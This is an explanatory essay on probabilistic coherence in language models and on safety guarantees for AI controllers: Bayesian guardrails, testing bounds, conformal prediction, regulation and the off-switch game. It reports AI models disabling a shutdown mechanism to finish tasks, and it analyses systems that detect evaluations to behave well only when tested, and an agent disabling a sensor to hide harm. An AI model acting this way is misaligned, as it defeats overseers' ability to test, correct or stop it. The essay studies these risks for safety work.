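Each statement's price also converges over time, and the limiting prices are coherent, meaning they follow the rules of probability. If the prices of a statement and its negation stayed at 0.3 and 0.6 forever, a trader could keep buying both at a profit.

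But the criterion guarantees nothing about today's prices. If we replaced the first million days of prices with random numbers, the market would still meet it, because nobody can make an unlimited profit in a limited time. A program that meets the criterion could today assign 0.3 to "8,051 is prime" and 0.6 to its negation. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. Instead of omniscience, logical induction requires that a reasoner not go on missing patterns it could efficiently find. This requirement is more reasonable, but an engineer can't check whether a machine has met it by a given date.

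### A language model has several probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The calculation ensures that these probabilities add up to 1, but they are probabilities of what text comes next. If we ask "Is the label X?" and then "Is the label not X?", the model calculates the two answers separately, so the two probabilities of "yes" need not add up to 1.

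*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested this with 160 items, each with exactly one of three possible labels. Some items asked whether one sentence implied another, and the rest asked what a medical study had found. The researchers measured the probability that Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, assigned to "yes" as its first token, and separately asked the model to state a probability. They also tested Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text.

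| Source of the probabilities | Average sum for "X" and "not X" | Average distance from 1 | Pairs with both on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.74 | 0.293 | 42% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated | 1.05 | 0.122 | 12% |
| Jev | 1.05 | 0.064 | 7% |

According to its token probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Its stated probabilities tended to err in the opposite direction, so "the model's probability" is ambiguous unless we say how it was obtained. Even Jev's errors were about five times what random variation between repeated answers would produce, and its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average.

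Andrews reports that Yamin and colleagues asked language models for probabilities in decision tasks and found that these probabilities did not fully explain the models' choices. Researchers could test behaviour alone by offering a model bets on "faulty" and "sound" at many prices, then checking whether one probability function and one set of preferences about money explained all the bets it bought. Andrews describes a test of this kind but found no study that had tried it on language models.

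### How large are the violations?

Most of the recent evidence concerns stated probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models a stock's recent returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them, each in a separate conversation. One model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, but gave the two combined 0.82 instead of 0.78.

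The measure of incoherence was the profit a bettor could guarantee. It ranged from about 0.2p per £1 staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20p against Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This correlation doesn't show that coherence causes accuracy, since a more capable model may be better at both.

Small changes to the questions had large effects. In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, telling the model that the user's phone battery was at 70% made its forecasts less coherent, and some other irrelevant remarks raised the guaranteed profit roughly tenfold. Asking about all 14 events in one question almost eliminated the profit. In all five repetitions, 95% of the answers were identical, so random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence.

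Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, set a harder problem with Bengio and colleagues' Predictor in mind, since the Predictor can answer a question by averaging over possible explanations. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. From their past records, the probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance must then be

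$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307$$

Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in separate conversations and compared each model's direct answer with the average implied by its other answers. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent, with an average gap of 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

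Simpler checks would have missed most of this. The models' probabilities for "careful" and "careless" nearly always added up to 1, and every model did well on straightforward calculations. The gaps were largest for chains of linked claims with evidence described in words. *OptimismBench* (2026) also found that the result depends on which rule is tested. Five models gave "A and B" a higher probability than A on at most 10% of English items, but broke an expected ordering on 28% to 33% of another set.

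Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equally large gaps on average, but GLM's mostly cancelled out across the wordings and Gemini's did not, so averaging answers across wordings would help GLM much more.

Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200. That comparison is weak evidence because different companies built the models, but Potash also found no benefit from longer reasoning within individual models. Step-by-step reasoning can still help a weaker model. Matta and colleagues found that it reduced LLaMA-3-8B's average violation of the product rule from 0.244 to 0.144 when they measured the model's confidence by the agreement between its repeated answers.

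In every model Potash tested, larger gaps went with larger errors. This is partly unavoidable, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. But you can't tell from the gap which answer to trust. The average calculated from a model's other answers was closer to the truth than its direct answer on only 39% to 49% of questions, depending on the model.

### Does making forecasts coherent make them more accurate?

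We can always make a set of forecasts coherent by moving it to the nearest coherent set. By the accuracy argument, this never increases the total squared error, but it can make an individual forecast worse. Suppose forecasts of 0.3 for "fault" and 0.6 for "no fault" are moved to 0.35 and 0.65. If the valve is sound, the squared error for "fault" rises from 0.09 to about 0.12.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to improve coherence and accuracy together. For each forecasting question, they generated related ones, such as its negation or a version with a higher threshold. GPT-5.1 searched the news and answered each question separately. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the answers and their reasoning and revise the probabilities. The training rewarded both accuracy and coherence, and discouraged large changes. They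 measured accuracy on 1,587 new questions with the Brier score, the average squared error.

| Method | Change in Brier score (lower is better) | Change in violations of additivity | Change in violations of ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

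The last two methods removed every violation, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other reduced it. When the trained model wasn't given the reasoning behind the forecasts, its improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. So most of the improvement depended on information in that reasoning and can't be credited to coherence alone.

Training for accuracy can also improve coherence, though unevenly. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to forecast events. A measure of how much someone could exploit the model's inconsistencies fell by 15% overall and by 75% for questions involving "and", but the model became less consistent about negation.

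### Where to insist on coherence

A system can be fully coherent when one manageable model produces all its probabilities. The inspection system can calculate the probabilities of "cracked", "leaking" and "cracked or leaking" from a single circuit, so they should be consistent with each other.

Coherence can only be an ideal for a reasoner that must answer any question. Even checking for it becomes impractical as the number of possible outcomes grows. If each day's stock return falls into one of four ranges, four days have 256 possible outcomes, which a computer can check easily, but thirty days have more than 10¹⁸. We can still check selected groups of answers, but passing those checks doesn't show that the rest are coherent.

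I think coherence is most useful for language models as a diagnostic check. An engineer can run it before anyone knows the outcomes, and a large violation is a good reason to distrust the model's probabilities. Passing is a much weaker reason to trust them, since a coherent forecaster can still be badly calibrated. When several of the probabilities feed into the same decision, though, the engineer should insist that they be coherent. She can ask for them all at once and correct any remaining incoherence, but she will have to compare them with real outcomes to find out whether the correction made them more accurate.

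## Where does a safety guarantee need probability?

Suppose the operators of a chemical plant want a guarantee that its AI controller won't burst a pipe. The controller could calculate the probability of a burst before each action and act only if that probability is low enough. The guarantee would then depend on how accurate those calculations are. Or engineers could test the controller many times and use the results to estimate how often it might fail in future, even if the controller doesn't use probability.

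### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues study the first approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Nobody can test an AI system in every situation it may meet, so they propose a guardrail that checks each action just before the system takes it. The guardrail uses a set of theories about the world. Each theory gives a probability to everything the system might observe and to the harm an action might cause. As observations arrive, the guardrail updates the probability of each theory using Bayes' theorem.

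They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the harm, the others can outweigh the one who is right. Using the most pessimistic estimate avoids this, but then any member can veto every action, however implausible their theory. The guardrail therefore accounts for how plausible each theory is.

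Suppose the controller wants to open a bypass valve, and has three theories about the pipe behind it:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of a burst if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe is sound | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The pipe is worn | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| The pipe is cracked | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |

The products add up to 0.0125, so the ordinary Bayesian estimate of the chance of a burst is about 1.3%. The cautious guardrail instead finds the theory with the largest product, "cracked", and uses the 50% chance of a burst under that theory. If the plant's limit were 2%, the ordinary estimate would allow the action and the cautious one would forbid it.

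Once the true theory has become the most probable one, the cautious estimate can't be lower than the true chance of harm. When each theory's probability is multiplied by the chance of harm it gives, the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's. Since the chosen theory is no more probable, it must give at least as high a chance of harm. If the observations are independent and all come from the same source, and the true theory started with a probability above zero, it is certain to become the most probable theory eventually and remain so.

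The proof doesn't establish how long that takes. Suppose the pipe is cracked, but the data so far give "cracked" a probability of only 0.1%. The product for "cracked" is then 0.0005, so the guardrail chooses "worn" and estimates a 2% chance of a burst when the real chance is 50%.

### A bound that holds from the start

A controller's observations aren't usually independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use a result that resembles the limit on Anna's winnings when she bet against a true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, the probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its starting value. If the true theory starts at 1%, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that it never falls below 0.05%.

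The guardrail can therefore ignore theories that have become less probable than this. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the running total up to and including it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the guardrail will always keep the true theory. As long as it does, the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps is an upper limit on the real chance of harm.

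In the table, an α of 0.0004 keeps all three theories and gives a limit of 50%. An α of 0.05 keeps "worn", which has 8% of the running total of 0.98, but drops "cracked", so the limit falls to 2%. We can't have 95% confidence in this tighter limit, because that would require the true theory to have had a starting probability above 1.

The designer chooses the starting probabilities but doesn't know which theory is true, so nobody can check that α is small enough. If the system starts with a million equally probable theories, α has to be less than one in 20 million for 95% confidence. If the true theory isn't in the set, the bound doesn't apply. The probabilities may then settle on whichever false theory fits best, as with the inspection system that considered only two cracking rates, and that theory may be wrong about the harm.

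### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten features, which the agent can see. Only some features add to the reward, and an arm's average reward is the number of those features it has. The agent doesn't know which features they are, so it starts with all 1,024 possible sets equally probable and learns from the rewards it receives. If a single reward exceeds a set threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. Arms with higher average rewards are more likely to cause an explosion, so reward conflicts with safety, as a firm's profits can.

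They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls for each guardrail. A guardrail that knew the hidden list prevented nearly all explosions when it allowed only very small risks, but it often failed when it allowed a 10% risk on each pull, since 25 pulls at that risk would end in an explosion 93% of the time. Keeping the risk for the whole game below 0.1% would require a limit of about 0.004% per pull.

The guardrail that used the ordinary Bayesian average also prevented every explosion at low limits, but it let many through at higher ones. The cautious guardrail's results depended on α. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were common. In between, it did about as well as the ordinary average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

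So in this experiment the guardrail was either too cautious to be much use or not clearly better than the simpler method. Being 95% sure of keeping the true list would require α below 0.00005, which is at the over-cautious end of the range.

The researchers also checked how often the estimated risk was at least as high as the real risk. With a large α, this happened much more often than their theorem guarantees. But for arms with a real risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low, and the high overall rate came from the safer arms.

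The paper also considers an agent that tampers with the evidence of harm. Harm could mean that a burst has happened or that the sensor has recorded one. Both theories fit the same data as long as the sensor works, so no amount of that data can show the guardrail which is correct. A controller that only had to avoid recorded bursts could make an action look safe by disabling the sensor. If α is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until someone first tampers with the sensor. It can then block the tampering if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

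### What later versions added

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes using a system like this as a guardrail that checks the actions of another AI. It adds a rule that lets the guardrail refuse to answer questions that begin from a nearly impossible premise. The probability of harm given such a premise is one tiny number divided by another, and it is undefined if the premise has probability zero.

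In Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper, the Predictor's guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. This assumes that withholding is the safe choice, which may not be true for a plant controller in an emergency. Small increases can also accumulate. If each of a thousand answers multiplied the odds of a disaster by 1.01, together they would multiply them by about 21,000. So even if the Predictor's probabilities are exactly right, the paper needs a separate assumption that the whole series of answers stays within the limit.

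The 2024 paper left open what happens when a trained network only approximates the Bayesian probabilities. The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses part of this problem, which is the danger that training produces a Predictor whose errors work together to cause harm. Training starts from a random network and reduces its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the correct Bayesian ones. The theorem groups possible Predictors by their loss and states that

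$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share in any group. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability that a Predictor is dangerous after training is at most one in 10,000.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together, and a random network is unlikely to produce them. They expect C to be small because the training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. No one can calculate either number in practice. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors with a similar loss, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that R is small.

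The newer guarantee also uses a different standard of safety. The 2024 bound limits the harm under the true theory, so it has to assume that the true theory is in the set. The 2026 theorem avoids this assumption by measuring harm with the Bayesian probabilities, so it doesn't cover hazards that don't show up in the data.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Guarantees from testing don't depend on what the system believes. Suppose engineers run the controller through n independent trials and it never fails. If its real failure rate is p, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

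$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{gives}\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Three thousand trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the rate were 0.1% or higher, a run of that length would include at least one failure at least 95% of the time, so the claim has a severity of about 0.95. A Bayesian who began with all failure rates equally plausible would reach almost the same upper limit on the failure rate.

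A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the engineers would need 4,700 trials to support the same claim. They should fix the number of trials in advance. If they plan 3,000 trials but would extend to 4,700 after one failure, a controller with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has almost an 8% chance of passing, because it can pass at either point.

The same calculation shows why testing can't establish very low failure rates. To support aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours, the engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. That is more than 340,000 years for a single controller, or 34 years for 10,000 controllers running continuously. If the engineers change the software in a way that could affect safety, they can't simply count the old hours toward the new version.

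Engineers can reduce the testing by using what they know about the design. Suppose the plant has two separate shutdown systems, and a burst happens only if both fail in the same hour. If each fails in at most one hour in 32,000, and the failures are independent, both fail in at most about one hour in a billion. Each system then needs only about 96,000 hours of testing without a failure. But if a power surge disables both systems once in a million hours, the real failure rate is at least a thousand times the limit, and 96,000 hours of testing has a 91% chance of including no surge. The one-in-a-billion estimate therefore depends mostly on the assumption of independence, which the tests hardly examined.

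### Conformal prediction

Testing can also show how far to trust a system's predictions. Suppose a neural network estimates how much metal each pipe in the plant has lost. Its designers want to add a margin of error that is wide enough 95% of the time, but they don't know how the network's errors are distributed.

Conformal prediction solves this by ranking past errors. The engineers measure 99 pipes that were not used to train the network, and list how far each estimate was from the true value. If the 95th smallest error is 0.4 millimetres, they report every new estimate with a margin of plus or minus 0.4 millimetres.

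This works because the next pipe's error brings the list to 100 errors, and if that pipe is no different from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and so no larger than 0.4 millimetres. Ties can only increase this chance. The argument doesn't use a prior, and it works even if the network predicts badly, though the margin will then be wide.

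It does assume exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 pipes was equally probable. Independent pipes from the same source meet this condition. The assumption fails if the new pipe comes from another supplier, or if the engineers measured only the pipes that were easy to reach.

The 95% is also an average over both new pipes and possible sets of 99. With one particular set, the share of new pipes within the margin will usually be between 91% and 98%. More seriously, the errors may be concentrated in one group. If 5% of the pipes are very old, the network's predictions could be within the margin for every other pipe and outside it for every old one, and still meet the 95% guarantee. The old pipes are probably the ones that burst. The slot machine's risk estimates had the same weakness: they were reliable on average but too low for the most dangerous arms.

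The engineers could calibrate a separate margin for old pipes, but they would need to measure at least 19 old pipes for a 95% guarantee and at least 999 for a 99.9% guarantee. If only one pipe in twenty is old, they would have to look through about 20,000 pipes to find 999 old ones. They would also have to know in advance which groups need their own margin.

### When the conditions change

Test results apply only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose the controller passes 3,000 trials in mild weather but will spend 1% of its working life in severe cold. The tests don't measure how often it fails in the cold. Even if the 0.1% limit holds in mild weather, the overall failure rate could be as high as 1.1%.

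*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) compares statistical guarantees with mathematical proofs. A classifier trained on examples of safe and unsafe systems has a guarantee only for situations like those examples. A verifier can instead prove that a system is safe in every situation within a defined range, and that it will stay safe if its parameters change by less than a certain amount. This guarantee is exact and doesn't involve probability. But if the system starts to operate outside that range, someone has to produce a new proof, just as they would have to retrain the classifier.

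Engineers might prove that the plant's controller never lets the pressure exceed a safe level as long as the temperature stays between −10 and 40 degrees and the sensors work. To say how safe the plant is, they would still have to estimate how often the temperature will leave that range or a sensor will fail. A proof can remove the need for probability in the part of the problem it covers, but some uncertainty about the world usually remains.

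### A test that the system recognises

Tests also fail if the system behaves differently during them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during the test. The cars passed, but the tests weren't severe, because a car that polluted heavily on the road would have passed too.

An AI system could do this without anyone programming it to. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that AI systems can now detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. If the controller behaves well in every test it recognises, those tests can't count towards the guarantee. If it recognises 90% of the 3,000 trials, only the other 300 could have revealed the fault, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, the trials set no upper limit.

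Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much, and the engineers may not know what share of the tests the system recognises as tests. They could make the tests harder to distinguish from real use, or monitor the system after it goes into service, though they may then discover a fault only when it does harm.

The Predictor's designers try to avoid the problem by never rewarding the system for the effects of its answers, so that it has no reason to behave well only when watched. If this works, its good behaviour in tests is better evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. But this argument relies on how they trained the system and on the same assumptions as their theorem.

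### Rules for companies that can adapt

A company can adapt to a test as well. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator who can judge a company's AI model only by its results on a limited sample. They ask when the regulator can design licences that are worth buying for every company that meets the rule and for no company that breaks it. Each company pays an entry fee, and the licence sets how much it can earn based on the model's results.

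Suppose a diagnostic model must have an error rate below 6% for men and below 6% for women. Model A's error rate is 2% for men and 8% for women, and model B's is 8% for men and 2% for women, so neither meets the requirement. But a company that picks one of them at random for each patient has an error rate of 5% for each group, so it meets the requirement without improving either model.

No licence can treat all three correctly, because the random mixture's expected earnings are halfway between those of A and B. Any licence that is profitable for the mixture must therefore also be profitable for A or B.

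Singh and colleagues prove that suitable licences exist if and only if the results that break the rule form a credal set, which they require to be closed and convex, so that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Rules with several requirements often fail this test, because a company breaks the rule by failing any one requirement, and a mixture of two results that fail different requirements can meet them all. The regulator could ban the mixtures too, but that would exclude some companies that meet the rule.

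The mixture may be legitimate, since its patients do face a 5% error rate. The theorem shows that the regulator can't use these licences to allow the mixture while keeping out both A and B, but it doesn't settle whether the mixture should be allowed. It also assumes that companies care about their expected profit and know how their own models perform. So even here, where nobody asks the AI model for a probability, the regulator has to reason about sets of probabilities.

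### Why a robot might let people switch it off

When other safeguards fail, people may still be able to switch the system off. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that this safeguard does require the system itself to use probability. They cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who told language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would be shut down before completing their tasks. Some of the models sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish the work.

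"The Off-Switch Game" studies a robot whose goal is to satisfy a human's preferences, but which has to learn them from the human's choices. The robot is considering an action that might improve on the current situation. It can take the action, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human if she likes it and −6 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, acting has an expected value of 2. If it defers to a human who never makes mistakes, she will allow the action only when she likes it, so the expected value is 5. Deferring to such a human can never be worse than deciding for her.

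Real people make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly 20% of the time, deferring is worth 3.4, which is still better than acting:

| Robot's probability that she likes the action | Act | Do nothing | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 8.4 | 0 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 8 |

A robot that is certain what a person wants has no reason to defer to her, because she can only add mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove this for a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for the robot to defer to someone who makes mistakes, but the 90% row shows that it isn't sufficient. If asking takes time or effort, a robot that is certain won't defer even to someone who never makes mistakes.

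They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 imperfect choices. The robot never deferred when it kept only its best estimate of the human's preferences, but it sometimes did when it used any of three approximate Bayesian methods. The differences between those methods were small.

### Choices that people can't rank

A person may also have several goals and no fixed way to trade them off. A plant manager might be unable to rank a faster process against a cleaner one. If she has to choose, she may pick speed one day and cleanliness the next, and a robot that assumes she has a single scale of value will treat the change as an error. If the robot is also certain what she wants, it will have a reason not to defer to her, even though she has done nothing irrational.

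Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually train language models this way, asking people which of two answers is better without letting them say they can't compare the two. They propose allowing that reply and having the robot learn a separate scale for each goal. Deferring to a manager who makes no mistakes is then never worse than the alternatives on every scale, which restores the earlier result.

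The manager's preferences are incomplete, but the robot can still have an ordinary probability function over what those preferences might be, so it doesn't need a credal set. Critics of the original model had suggested using sets of probabilities, and the paper replies that a precise Bayesian learner can discover imprecise preferences.

### Obeying before everything else

The shutdown problem is to design a robot that doesn't prevent its shutdown when people want it, doesn't cause it when they don't, and otherwise gets on with its work. A designer could give the robot a bonus of, say, 100 for obeying a shutdown order. But if each completed task is worth 1, a robot that could complete 101 more tasks by ignoring the order would ignore it. Enough tasks would outweigh a bonus of any size.

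Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend that the robot first compare its options by whether they obey the shutdown instruction, and consider their value for the task only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh an order to stop. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

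Strict priorities are hard to combine with uncertainty. If "do not kill" came before everything else, a robot could never drive a car, because every journey has some chance of a fatal accident. The paper accepts this, but argues that "shut down when told" is clear enough to avoid the problem, provided the plant can reach a safe state without the robot. This may be too optimistic. A robot that put the probability of obeying before everything else might spend all its time checking whether someone had pressed the shutdown button, since one more check could always raise that probability slightly.

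The paper's proofs assume that the robot reasons by Bayes' theorem, maximizes expected value and has no aim except to satisfy the human's preferences. They also assume that the robot knows how error-prone the human is and that she reports her choices honestly. The guarantee can fail if the human and the robot have different beliefs about the world, since they may then disagree about an action even though they want the same thing. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work.

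The word "requires" in the title is therefore too strong for machines in general. A circuit breaker cuts the power when someone presses a button, without representing any uncertainty about what that person wants, and engineers can test how often it fails. The proofs matter when a controller can disable the breaker and decides whether to do so by comparing expected results.
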